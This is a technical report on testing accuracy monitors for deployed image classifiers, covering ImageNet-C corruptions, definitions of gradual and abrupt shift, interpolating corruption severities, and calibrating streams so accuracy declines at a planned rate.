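# Testing performance monitors for image classifiers on gradual and abrupt distribution shifts

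## Slow and sudden loss of accuracy in deployed image classifiers

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "school bus". Its developers measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on a test set labelled by people. This figure holds for pictures that resemble the test set. Once the classifier is deployed in a factory or hospital, the pictures can change because a camera ages or the lighting differs, and accuracy can fall. A performance monitor is a procedure that tracks a deployed classifier's inputs, outputs or errors and raises an alarm when accuracy seems to have fallen.

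Accuracy loss in a deployed classifier is hard to detect because measuring accuracy requires correct labels for the images it has classified. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* that labels are often unavailable in production and that collecting them takes time and money. Ordinary software monitoring, which tracks response times and error messages, doesn't detect the problem, because a classifier behind a fogged lens still returns a well-formed label at its usual speed. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call failures of this kind silent in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources.

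A monitor therefore compares the current stream of images, and the classifier's outputs for them, with a reference set. This set contains either images from a period when the classifier was working well or scores computed from those images. Many monitors first reduce each image to a single number. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class and high when it is spread over many. They compare each new value with the values from a fixed set of 100 to 4,000 clean images. Other monitors also use a small number of correct labels, where the operator is willing to pay for them. A monitor produces either an alarm or a running estimate of accuracy, on which the operator can set an alarm threshold.

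Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that, without labels, changes in the inputs and predictions have to serve as a proxy for accuracy. The proxy is imperfect because a classifier that starts to predict "toucan" twice as often may be failing, or it may be receiving more images of toucans.

### Covariate shift

Let X be an image and Y its correct label. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses the usual definition of covariate shift, in which P(X), the distribution of images, changes while P(Y | X), the distribution of labels for a given image, stays the same. For example, dust on a camera lens changes photographs of toucans but not their correct label. P(Y | X) can also change, as when a factory tightens its standard and starts counting a previously acceptable scratch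 as a defect. A monitor that has images but no labels can in principle detect covariate shift, but it can't detect a change in P(Y | X) alone.

Visible does not mean harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example in which points in a square crowd towards one corner while the rule that decides their class stays put; a model that separates the classes well goes on doing so. They argue that an alarm should depend on the damage, and they write the condition for one as

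R_T > R_S + ε,

where R_S is the model's expected loss on the original distribution, R_T its expected loss on the new one, and ε the tolerance. If the loss counts wrong labels, ε is the drop in accuracy that the operator accepts before wanting an alarm. With a tolerance of 0.05, a change that costs the classifier two percentage points is benign, however conspicuous it looks in the pictures.

### ImageNet-C

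Research on covariate shift in images relies heavily on one benchmark, ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used algorithms to degrade the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 15 types of corruption in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions and what they imitate |
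|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion (a fast-moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
| Weather | snow, frost (ice crystals on a lens or window), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

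Each type comes at five severities, numbered 1 to 5, which makes 75 degraded versions of the validation images. Images at the same severity still vary randomly; for example, each foggy picture has its own fog pattern. Since the original labels carry over, the tester can measure accuracy exactly at every severity, which operators of real systems cannot do. The degradation is close to covariate shift but doesn't fit it perfectly, because dense enough fog hides what is behind it, and the label can then be determined only from the original photograph.

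Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark to rank classifiers, and their main score shows how little time has to do with it. For a classifier f and corruption c, the Corruption Error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where Eₛ is the error rate of f at severity s and Aₛ that of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. ResNet-50, a standard network that mislabels 23.9% of clean images, averages 76.7% on this score over the 15 corruptions. The sum is the same in whatever order the severities come. ImageNet-C is thus a shelf of separate test sets, and anyone who wants a stream, with a before and an after, has to decide which severity comes when. A slow stream also needs strengths between the five published ones, which a tester can generate by interpolation.

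A sister dataset, ImageNet-P, does contain sequences, each more than 30 frames long, but its perturbations are deliberately small, so the images stay close to the clean ones. Its scores count how often the predicted label changes from frame to frame. This makes it poorly suited to testing a monitor for lost accuracy, which requires a stream in which accuracy falls.

### Abrupt and gradual shift

An abrupt shift occurs when, for example, a technician replaces the camera over a conveyor belt with a cheaper model and every image from then on is noisier. A gradual shift occurs when the old camera stays and dust gathers on its lens. An inspector would notice no difference between consecutive images, but after a year they may be as poor as those from the cheaper camera. A test stream simulates the abrupt shift by jumping from clean images to a fixed severity of corruption, and the gradual shift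 by raising the severity in small steps.

Koebler and colleagues give the standard formal condition. Let Pₜ be the joint distribution of images and labels at time step t. The shift over steps 0 to T is gradual if

W(Pₜ, Pₜ₋₁) ≤ Δₜ for every t = 1, …, T,

where W is the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability from place to place, when the cost of each move is the distance it covers.

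The condition separates gradual from abrupt shifts only once someone has fixed a small bound Δₜ and the length of a time step. With a large enough Δₜ, the replaced camera would also count as gradual. The total shift and the number of steps limit how small the bound can be. Let D be the distance between the clean distribution and the final one. By the triangle inequality, the distances covered by the individual steps add up to at least D, so in a stream of T steps the largest is at least D/T. In an abrupt stream, a single step covers all of D. The ImageNet-C test by Koebler and colleagues spreads each shift over 20 steps, so no bound below D/20 could hold throughout.

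Corruptions make the condition easy to meet. One way to turn the images at severity 2.0 into those at severity 2.1 is to move each picture to its own slightly worse copy, with the label unchanged. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance moved under any such plan, so it cannot exceed the average distance between a picture and its copy. If the corruption changes smoothly with severity, small steps in severity therefore ensure small steps in distribution. The size of those steps depends on whether distances are measured between raw pixels or between the network's internal activations, which Koebler and colleagues use for real photographs. The bound does not apply to accuracy, which can hold steady for many small steps and then drop within a few.

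### Two meanings of "gradual"

Research on concept drift, the field that studies learning from changing data streams, uses "gradual" differently. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives a sensor that slowly wears out and loses precision as an example of *incremental* drift, which passes through many intermediate states. In *gradual* drift, old and new alternate for a while, as when a reader moves from news about dwellings to news about holiday homes but keeps going back. By these definitions, dust building up on a lens causes incremental drift. Drift would be gradual if a factory installed new cameras one at a time, so that a growing share of its pictures came from the new model.

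*Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an earlier overview, notes that the literature had been using "gradual" for both patterns, and reserves "incremental" or "stepwise" for the one with intermediate states. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) instead defines drift as gradual if the change over a set period stays below a set maximum, much as in the Wasserstein condition, and as incremental if every step also leads away from the old state and towards the new one. Under these definitions, daylight that brightens and dims by small amounts would be gradual but not incremental. Usage still varies. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) separates the two kinds but classes slowly degrading machinery as gradual drift, where Gama and colleagues would have called it incremental. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) follows the survey's usage.

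The Wasserstein condition does not distinguish a slow rise in the share of heavily corrupted pictures from a slowly fogging lens. If a fraction a of the pictures is heavily corrupted and the rest are clean, raising a by 0.05 moves the distribution by exactly 0.05 × D, where D is the Wasserstein distance between the clean and corrupted distributions, so a slow enough rise meets the condition, as slow fogging does. The two cases pose different problems for a monitor. In the mixture, a few pictures are badly damaged from the start, and according to the 2010 overview, such early cases are easy to mistake for random noise. With the fogging lens, every picture is slightly worse and none stands out.

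Accuracy also differs between the two patterns. A classifier might be right on 76% of clean images and 30% of heavily blurred ones. If half the images are heavily blurred, its accuracy is the midpoint, 53%. If all of them are blurred at half strength, its accuracy could be 70% or 40%, and it has to be measured. This report uses "gradual" for both patterns and adds "incremental" or "alternating" where the difference matters. A stream of interpolated corruption is incremental.

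### Three families of monitor and the claim under test

Monitors fall into three groups according to what they measure. The first group compares distributions and raises an alarm when new images or scores no longer resemble the reference set. The entropy monitor of Liu and colleagues is one example. The second group checks predictions against correct labels and raises an alarm when the error rate has risen by more than the tolerance. It includes the procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas and a recent extension that needs fewer labels, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues present in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). The third group estimates current accuracy from unlabelled images and the model's outputs. It includes the method of Koebler and colleagues and the tool MOVAL, which Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues present in *Estimating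 Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). Methods in this group commonly assume that P(Y | X) has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

The claim being tested is that monitors tuned on abrupt shifts can miss a slow decline in accuracy. Tuning a monitor means choosing its alarm threshold, its reference set and the number of recent images it uses at once. A monitor misses a decline if it raises no alarm, or raises one only long after the loss of accuracy has exceeded the tolerance. For example, an alarm 3,000 images after dust first appears is not a miss if accuracy was acceptable for the first 2,900.

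Koebler and colleagues call gradual shifts more insidious than sudden ones because they can progress without anything looking wrong at any one moment. Podkopaev and Ramdas expect slow drift to be more realistic in practice, and Gama and colleagues found that many methods for adapting to drift assume a sudden change. However, a slow decline, unlike a sudden one, gives a monitor a long run of mildly degraded images to gather evidence from before the damage is serious. Which effect is larger may well depend on the family.

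Published tests provide little evidence of how the same monitor performs on sudden and gradual shifts. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production. In recent image experiments, Liu and colleagues switch directly from clean ImageNet images to severity 5 and test gradual drift only on synthetic scores. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with smaller images, and keeps the severity fixed throughout each stream of 5,000 corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues gradually raise the severity of Gaussian noise from 0 to 2, and Koebler and colleagues interpolate over 20 steps. None of these four experiments tests the same monitor, with the same settings, on both a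 sudden and a gradual version of the same corruption.

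## How to make corruption strength continuous

In the ImageNet-C code, each corruption is a function with one or more constants, and the severity, from 1 to 5, only determines their values. To get Gaussian noise at severity 2.5, a tester can either run the function with constants between those for severities 2 and 3, or blend the pixels of the two finished images. Blending needs only the downloaded dataset, but the result can be less corrupted than either of the images blended. Interpolating the constants avoids this, although several corruptions need extra care.

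### The constants behind the five severities

The software library YAMLE adapts the original ImageNet-C functions to support more image sizes and implements motion blur differently. For images wider than 64 pixels, it uses the following constants for four of the corruptions. The "clean" column, added here, gives the value that leaves an image unchanged.

| Corruption | Constant | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
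|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Contrast | share of contrast kept | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Defocus blur | disk radius in pixels | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Defocus blur | smoothing of the disk's edge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| JPEG compression | quality | no compression | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

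The first three functions rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise adds a random number with mean zero to every colour value and clips the result to that range. The contrast function replaces a colour value x with m + c(x − m), where m is the image's mean for that colour and c is the constant. At severity 5, a twentieth of the original contrast remains. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disk around it. The JPEG function compresses the image at the chosen quality and then decompresses it.

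The same severity number represents different corruption strengths at different image sizes. For images of 32 pixels or less, the size used in CIFAR-10-C, the noise standard deviations in YAMLE range only from 0.04 to 0.10, so severity 5 adds less noise per pixel than severity 2 does on a full-sized image. A tester has to use the constants for the image size in use.

### Interpolating the constants

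Let cₖ be the constant at whole severity k, with c₀ the clean value. For a severity s between k and k + 1, piecewise-linear interpolation gives

c(s) = (k + 1 − s) · cₖ + (s − k) · cₖ₊₁.

For Gaussian noise at severity 2.5, this is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.15. At severity 0.5 it is 0.04. The formula returns the published constants at whole severities, so a tester can check measured accuracy there against published results. The constants are unevenly spaced, however. The standard deviation rises by 0.04 between severities 1 and 2 and by 0.12 between severities 4 and 5, so if severity climbs at a steady rate, the standard deviation grows three times as fast in the second interval as in the first.

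ImageNet-C has no severity 0, so the tester has to supply one by finding the constant at which the corruption function returns the image unchanged. This constant is not always 0. For contrast it is 1, and a factor of 0 would turn the image into a flat patch of its mean colour.

The constant for shot noise is a photon count, c, which falls from 60 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. A clean image corresponds to an infinite count, so c cannot be interpolated between clean and severity 1. The noise's standard deviation can be, because it is proportional to 1/√c, which is 0 for a clean image and 0.129 at severity 1. The halfway value is 0.065, which corresponds to a count of 240.

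When a function has several constants, usually only some control strength. Fog has one constant for density and another for texture. Texture makes no difference at density 0, so the tester can let density fall to 0 and hold texture at its severity 1 value. Below severity 1, the width of the edge smoothing in defocus blur should likewise stay at 0.1, because OpenCV, the image library that performs the smoothing, replaces a width of 0 with a larger default.

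### Why blending stored images can reverse the order

Downloads of ImageNet-C include only whole-number severities. The TensorFlow catalogue, for example, lists Gaussian noise at severities 1 and 2 as separate datasets. Averaging may seem an easy way to fill the gap.

Suppose a tester averages the stored copies of a photograph x at severities 2 and 3. The copies are x + e₂ and x + e₃, where e₂ and e₃ are independent noise with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.18. Their average is x + (e₂ + e₃)/2. Since the variances of independent noise add up, the standard deviation of the noise in the average is

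√(0.12² + 0.18²) / 2 ≈ 0.108.

The blend's noise level is well below the intended 0.15, and even below the 0.12 of severity 2. Where one copy has a pixel that is too bright, the other often has it too dark, so the errors partly cancel. On the interpolated scale, the blend is at about severity 1.7.

An even mixture is not the worst case. With weight w on the severity 3 copy and 1 − w on the severity 2 copy, the standard deviation is

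√((1 − w)² · 0.12² + w² · 0.18²).

As w grows from 0, this falls from 0.12 to a minimum of about 0.100 at w = 0.31, then climbs back to 0.12 at w = 0.62 before rising to 0.18. The images are therefore cleaner than at severity 2 for the first three-fifths of what should be a steady worsening to severity 3. A similar dip occurs between each of the other pairs of neighbouring severities from 1 upwards, so a stream meant to decline steadily from clean to severity 5 would contain four recoveries. A monitor that correctly stayed silent during a recovery would look slow.

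Blending works if both copies use the same noise draw. If x is the clean image and z is noise with standard deviation 1, the copies are x + 0.12z and x + 0.18z, and their average is x + 0.15z, the same result as interpolating the constant. But the released functions draw fresh noise at every call, so a tester would have to regenerate the images to share a draw, and could just as well interpolate the constants while doing so.

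All these figures ignore clipping at 0 and 1, which removes part of the noise from very dark and very bright pixels. The spread in real images is therefore somewhat smaller than the constant.

Randomness causes the problem, and blending is harmless for some deterministic corruptions. The contrast formula is linear in c, so averaging a picture at c = 0.3 with the same picture at c = 0.2 gives the picture at c = 0.25, apart from rounding. The same holds for brightness as long as no pixel reaches the upper limit.

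### Corruptions that do not interpolate cleanly

In PyTorch's *JPEG* documentation, JPEG quality is a whole number from 1 to 100, and lower numbers mean stronger compression. Quality falls from 10 at severity 4 to 7 at severity 5, with only two settings in between. Raising severity in steps of 0.25 gives quality values of 10, 9.25, 8.5, 7.75 and 7. If 8.5 rounds to 8, two successive steps have identical compression. Random rounding avoids this. At 8.5, about half the images get quality 8 and the rest get 9, so the average changes smoothly even though each image has a whole-number setting. Strictly speaking, the shift then alternates between settings, but only between adjacent ones.

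JPEG compression changes an image slightly even at quality 100. If the pipeline already stores every image as a JPEG, the storage quality is a convenient value for severity 0, because compressing an image again at the same quality changes almost nothing.

Other whole-number constants vary in how much trouble they cause. Pixelation shrinks the image to a whole number of pixels. An image 224 pixels wide shrinks to 67 pixels at severity 4 and 56 at severity 5, which leaves ten widths in between, so rounding hardly matters. Frosted-glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels a set number of times, but that number runs 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 for severities 1 to 5, so no rounding rule can make it increase smoothly.

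Defocus blur accepts a fractional radius, but changing the fraction often has no effect. The disk includes every grid point whose distance from the centre is at most the radius. No grid point lies at a distance between √20 ≈ 4.47 and 5, so the disk covers the same 69 points throughout that range, and all severities from about 2.24 to just under 2.5 give exactly the same blur. A radius below 1 covers only the centre point, so the image is unchanged until severity 0.33.

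Above a radius of 8, the function builds a grid from minus the radius to plus the radius in steps of 1. At severity 4.25 the radius is 8.5, so the grid has no central point and the whole picture shifts by half a pixel. A fixed grid from −10 to 10 removes the shift. To remove the plateaus as well, a tester can weight each point by the share of its square that lies inside the disk, but this slightly changes the images at the published severities.

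Frost mixes the photograph with a random patch cut from one of five pictures of ice. The two mixing weights can be interpolated, from (1, 0) for a clean image to (1, 0.4) at severity 1 and (0.8, 0.6) at severity 2. A fixed random seed for each photograph keeps the patch the same at every severity. Without it, the ice could change far more between severities 2.0 and 2.1 than the corruption strength does. Blending stored frost images doesn't solve this, because the result shows two overlapping patches, each at roughly half strength. YAMLE's frost function stops with an error on images wider than 64 pixels, so full-sized frost needs the original code.

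When a corruption has several constants, interpolating them between two severities may not give intermediate damage. The elastic function moves each pixel by a random displacement, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together. If a is the strength of the displacements and b is the width of the smoothing, both as fractions of the image's side, local stretching grows with a/b². From severity 2 to severity 3, a drops from 2 to 0.05 and b from 0.08 to 0.01, so a/b² rises from about 310 to 500. At severity 2.9, linear interpolation gives a = 0.245 and b = 0.017, so a/b² is about 850 and fine detail is more warped than at severity 3. Snow has seven constants, and the one that enlarges the flakes is 3, 2, 4, 4.5 and 2.5 from severity 1 to 5. For corruptions like these, the only way to tell whether a fractional severity does intermediate damage is to measure accuracy.

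Even well-behaved corruptions have a large gap between the clean image (severity 0) and severity 1. Contrast falls from 1 to 0.4 across that gap, then by only 0.35 over the other four severities. If severity rises in steps of 0.25, each of the first four steps removes 0.15 of the original contrast, six times as much as each step between severities 1 and 2. A stream with these steps would have its largest changes at the start, where a test of slow decline most needs small ones. Finer steps between severities 0 and 1 fix this.

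Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured how unevenly the five settings cover visible damage. Their scale runs from 0, for an intact image, to 1, for one that has lost all its visual information. They divided it into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian blur, which is not one of the standard 15 corruptions, covered 56.4% of the scale, mostly in the middle. For their own test sets, they drew the constants at random from a continuous range, then sorted the images by measured damage. The damage from a given constant, and so from a severity such as 1.3, can vary widely between photographs. Extra brightness, for example, hides objects in a bright picture but can reveal them in a dark one.

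### Compression in the stored files

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, and they point out that an image with Gaussian noise is therefore also slightly affected by compression. In the notes to their code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, they strongly recommend using these files instead of computing corruptions in memory, because this makes evaluation deterministic and consistent. That advice is sensible for ranking classifiers, but people testing monitors can't follow it at fractional severities because no stored files exist for them.

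A test can mislead if the image files are handled differently once the corruption begins. Suppose the clean phase of a stream uses the original ImageNet photographs and the rest uses images that the tester has corrupted and saved again. The later images have been compressed one more time, and perhaps cropped and resized differently. At severity 0.05, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.004, about one of the 255 steps between black and white. The extra compression can easily change the pixels more than that, so a gradual stream would contain a hidden jump at its first step. A monitor that compares distributions might then raise its alarm almost at once, and the tester would record a misleadingly short detection delay for a shift that had barely begun.

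The same problem occurs later in the stream if whole-number severities come from the downloaded dataset and fractional ones are generated in memory. The compression then switches on and off as the stream passes severities 1, 2, 3 and 4.

As a control, the tester passes clean images through the same pipeline at severity 0. This means decoding, resizing and cropping them, applying the corruption function with its clean constant, and saving them at the same JPEG quality as the other images. The monitor's reference set needs the same treatment. Using a lossless format such as PNG throughout would also work, but accuracy might then differ slightly from published figures for the stored files.

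To check the result, the tester can run the monitor on a long stream of severity 0 images. If the monitor raises more false alarms than its settings allow, and the photographs come from the same pool as the reference set, some difference in processing remains between the stream and the reference set.

The following pseudocode covers Gaussian noise and contrast:

```
values = {
    noise:    [0, 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38],
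    contrast: [1, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05]
}

function constant(corruption, s):        # s from 0 to 5
    k = min(floor(s), 4)
    f = s - k
    c = values[corruption]
    return (1 - f) * c[k] + f * c[k + 1]

function make_image(photo, corruption, s):
    x = crop(resize(decode(photo))) / 255
    set_random_seed(photo.id)            # same draw at every severity
    x = apply(corruption, x, constant(corruption, s))
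    x = round(255 * clip(x, 0, 1))
    return decode(save_jpeg(x, quality = Q))   # one Q for all images
```

The clean phase and the reference set use the same function with s = 0. The seed depends on the photograph, so a gradual and an abrupt stream can contain the same picture with the same noise pattern at different strengths. If all photographs shared one seed, every picture would have the same speckles in the same places, and a monitor could learn to recognise them. The function rounds pixel values because cutting off the decimals would darken noisy pictures by about half a brightness step on average, while leaving clean ones unchanged.

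Reusing the same random seed keeps the pattern of Gaussian noise the same across severities because the generator multiplies one underlying draw by the standard deviation. The pattern of shot noise can still change with severity because its generator uses a varying number of random values.

### Two published step sizes

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) interpolated the ImageNet-C constants from severity 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, giving 21 levels including the clean one. They did this for Continually Changing Corruptions, a benchmark for classifiers that adapt themselves during use. For Gaussian noise, one step changes the standard deviation by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the severity. *RDumb* gives no rule for whole-number constants such as JPEG quality. To reproduce the images exactly, a tester should consult the script generate.py in the *RDumb* GitHub repository, which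 builds on the ImageNet-C code.

Koebler and colleagues interpolated each of their shifts over 20 steps, with 500 images per shift from ten ImageNet classes. If the steps run evenly from clean to severity 5, each is 0.25 wide and the two grids coincide. If they run from severity 1 to 5, each is about 0.2 wide and the range between clean and severity 1 is missing. The paper does not specify the endpoints or whether they interpolated constants or pixels. For their experiment with handwritten digits, they adapted existing perturbation code to continuous settings, which suggests that they interpolated constants for the photographs as well. Readers can look for both details in their published code.

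This matters more for some shifts than for others. Koebler and colleagues tested blur, contrast, brightness, rotation, scale, shear and translation. None of these is noise, so the reversal described above does not arise. For contrast and brightness, the two methods agree almost exactly. For blur, averaging a weakly and a strongly blurred picture still gives a blurred picture of roughly intermediate sharpness.

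The two methods give different results on the other four. Interpolating the constant between rotations of 10° and 20° gives an image rotated by 15°, whereas blending the pixels gives one with two faint copies of every edge. A classifier may well respond differently to the two, and an accuracy measured on one would not apply to the other.

Rotation, scale, shear and translation are also not among the 15 standard corruptions, although the paper describes all seven shifts as coming from ImageNet-C. The sister dataset ImageNet-P does include rotation, scaling and translation. A tester who wants to repeat the experiment therefore needs the paper's code for these four shifts. They also have to find out which of ImageNet-C's several blurs the paper used.

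Once the constants are continuous, a tester can use finer steps than either grid and give every image its own severity. In a stream of 10,000 images that goes from clean to severity 5, severity then rises by 0.0005 per image. For Gaussian noise, each step adds at most 0.00006 to the standard deviation, far less than one brightness step. JPEG compression and defocus blur gain little from such fine steps unless the tester has first dealt with their plateaus.

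## How to plan the decline and build matched streams

The simplest schedule for a gradual stream raises severity steadily, but accuracy seldom falls steadily in response. To get a decline of known speed, the tester has to measure how the classifier's accuracy depends on severity, then choose the severity that produces the accuracy wanted at each point. The tester can use the same measurements to build abrupt streams that lower accuracy by a comparable amount.

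### Equal steps in severity, unequal steps in accuracy

An accuracy curve shows one model's measured accuracy at each severity of one corruption, and some curves are nearly flat at first. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier built on CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, with ten ImageNet classes. Gaussian noise visibly lowered its accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise only from severity 4. If shot noise rose steadily from severity 0 to 5, the images would grow noisier over the first three-fifths of the stream while accuracy hardly changed. An alarm in that stretch would reflect a real change in the images but would be a false alarm about accuracy. With all 1,000 classes, accuracy would probably start falling earlier, because many ImageNet classes, such as the dog breeds, are hard to tell apart even in clean images.

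Other curves drop sharply between two adjacent severities. *COD10K-C* (2026) covers a different task, finding camouflaged objects in photographs, and two of the networks it tests lose much of their performance between blur severities 3 and 4. The paper's tentative explanation is that the textures these networks rely on stop being useful at that point. A classifier that relies on texture could show a similar drop.

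The type of corruption matters at least as much as its severity. Averaged over the five severities, ResNet-50 loses about 8 percentage points of accuracy under brightness changes, 23 under JPEG compression and 47 under Gaussian noise. These figures are derived from Hendrycks and Dietterich's results by multiplying AlexNet's loss under each corruption (its error rate minus its 43.5% error rate on clean images) by the reported ratio of ResNet-50's loss to AlexNet's. Matching the corruptions by how damaged the pictures look doesn't remove such differences. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six sensor faults to the standard corruptions and adjusts the strengths of these faults until standard measures of image quality, computed on 500 images per dataset, fall in roughly the same range as for ImageNet-C. At severity 5 the new corruptions are still often harsher than the old ones.

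A curve measured on one model also does not apply to another. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that a network trained partly on images with altered textures averages 41% accuracy under Gaussian noise, while one trained on noise chosen to mislead it averages 65%. Under brightness changes, the same two networks score 67% and 69%. Curves can also cross. Shen and colleagues compared two sizes of one network design under uniform noise. The larger network was more accurate until the noise had destroyed about 80% of the visual information, after which its accuracy dropped well below the smaller one's. A schedule that makes one of these networks decline steadily would therefore make the other's accuracy drop sharply near the end.

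### Measuring the curve

To measure a curve, the tester sets aside labelled images, corrupts all of them at each severity, and counts the correct predictions. These images must go through the same processing as those in the stream. The five published severities are too few, especially because the gap between clean images and severity 1 is large. Steps of 0.25 from 0 (clean) to 5 give 21 points, and the tester can add more where accuracy changes quickly.

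The number of images limits how precisely you can measure accuracy. If the true accuracy is about 70%, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points with 5,000 images and 2.0 points with 500. Where the curve is shallow, small errors in accuracy become large errors in severity. For example, where accuracy falls by 6 points per unit of severity, an error of 0.65 points shifts the chosen severity by 0.11 units, and an error of 2.0 points shifts it by a third of a unit.

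Using the same photographs at every severity gives a more precise estimate of how much accuracy changes, because most of the chance variation comes from which photographs are in the sample. Suppose that between two severities, 8% of the classifier's predictions change from right to wrong and 2% change from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 6 points. With 5,000 shared photographs, the standard error of the estimated fall is 0.44 points. With a separate set of 5,000 at each severity, it would be about 0.9 points.

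Even so, measured accuracy will sometimes rise slightly from one severity to the next by chance, and a curve that goes up and down can't be inverted. Shen and colleagues, who had the same problem with their randomly drawn corruption strengths, fitted a monotonic smoothing spline, a smooth curve that never rises, and fixed its starting point at the accuracy on clean images. Their horizontal axis was visible damage, but the method works equally well with severity. However, the spline would also hide a genuine improvement. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, has a separate category for corruptions that raise accuracy. If a rise is much larger than its standard error, the tester should keep it in the record and start the planned decline beyond it.

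### From the curve to a schedule

Let Aₖ be the measured accuracy at point k of the grid and sₖ the severity there. To find the severity for a wanted accuracy a between Aₖ and Aₖ₊₁, the tester interpolates in the other direction:

s = sₖ + (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ) · (Aₖ − a) / (Aₖ − Aₖ₊₁).

This example uses an invented curve with accuracies of 76, 70, 64, 55, 41 and 26% at severities 0 to 5. The average loss over severities 1 to 5 is 25 points, close to the estimate for ResNet-50 under JPEG compression. If the tester wants accuracy to fall by 10 points per 10,000 images, it should be 66% after the first 10,000. That is two-thirds of the way from 70% (severity 1) to 64% (severity 2), so the severity at that point should be 1.67.

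| Images since the decline began | Planned accuracy (%) | Severity needed | Accuracy if severity rose evenly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 1.67 | 70 |
| 20,000 | 56 | 2.89 | 64 |
| 30,000 | 46 | 3.64 | 55 |
| 40,000 | 36 | 4.33 | 41 |
| 50,000 | 26 | 5 | 26 |

The planned schedule covers a third of the severity range in the first 10,000 images and then slows down, because each added unit of severity lowers accuracy more at higher severities. If severity rises evenly instead, accuracy falls by 6 points over the first 10,000 images and 15 over the last 10,000. With a tolerance of 5 points, the planned stream becomes unacceptable after 5,000 images and the evenly rising one after about 8,300. Two laboratories could therefore both report a test on "gradual noise from clean to severity 5 over 50,000 images" even though their alarms were due thousands of images apart.

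A constant rate of decline is convenient but not required. The same inversion works for a decline that speeds up, slows down or stops halfway, as long as the planned accuracy never rises.

If accuracy stays flat over a range of severities, it is better to raise severity slowly through that range and begin the planned decline at its end. For example, if accuracy stayed at 76% up to severity 2, a schedule that lost accuracy from the first image would have to jump from severity 0 to 2, and the images would no longer change gradually. With the slower increase, detection delay can be measured from either the first corrupted image or the first loss of accuracy, which may be thousands of images apart.

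A schedule is also specific to one classifier. A tester comparing monitors on two classifiers can recalibrate the schedule for each, so that accuracy falls at the same rate but the images differ, or use the same images for both and let accuracy fall at different rates. Recalibrating is fairer for judging how quickly a monitor detects lost accuracy.

### Continually Changing Corruptions

Press and colleagues applied this kind of calibration on a far larger scale in a benchmark for classifiers that update some of their own parameters from unlabelled images. They wanted the images to keep changing while the difficulty stayed the same, so that a fall in accuracy would suggest a problem with the adaptation method. A first version appeared in the workshop paper *CCC* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), and *RDumb* describes the full construction.

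Every image receives two corruptions, one after the other. Each corruption has 21 possible severities, so a pair has 441 combinations. The 15 corruptions form 210 ordered pairs, which makes 92,610 settings. Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images at each setting, a total of more than 463 million corrupted images.

A stream starts with a single corruption. Each step either lowers that corruption's severity by 0.25 or raises the severity of a second one by 0.25, until only the second remains. A third then replaces the second in the same way. Many routes lead from one corruption to the next, and the algorithm picks the one whose average accuracy is closest to a target of 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Because the algorithm matches only the average over the route, accuracy at individual steps can differ from the target.

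At each step the stream contains 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 validation images, drawn at random and then randomly cropped and flipped. Combining three targets, these three speeds and three random orders of corruptions gives 27 streams of 7.5 million images each. In the medium version, a route has 34 settings on average, so at the fastest speed (1,000 images per step) one corruption turns into the next over about 34,000 images, and a stream contains about 220 such transitions.

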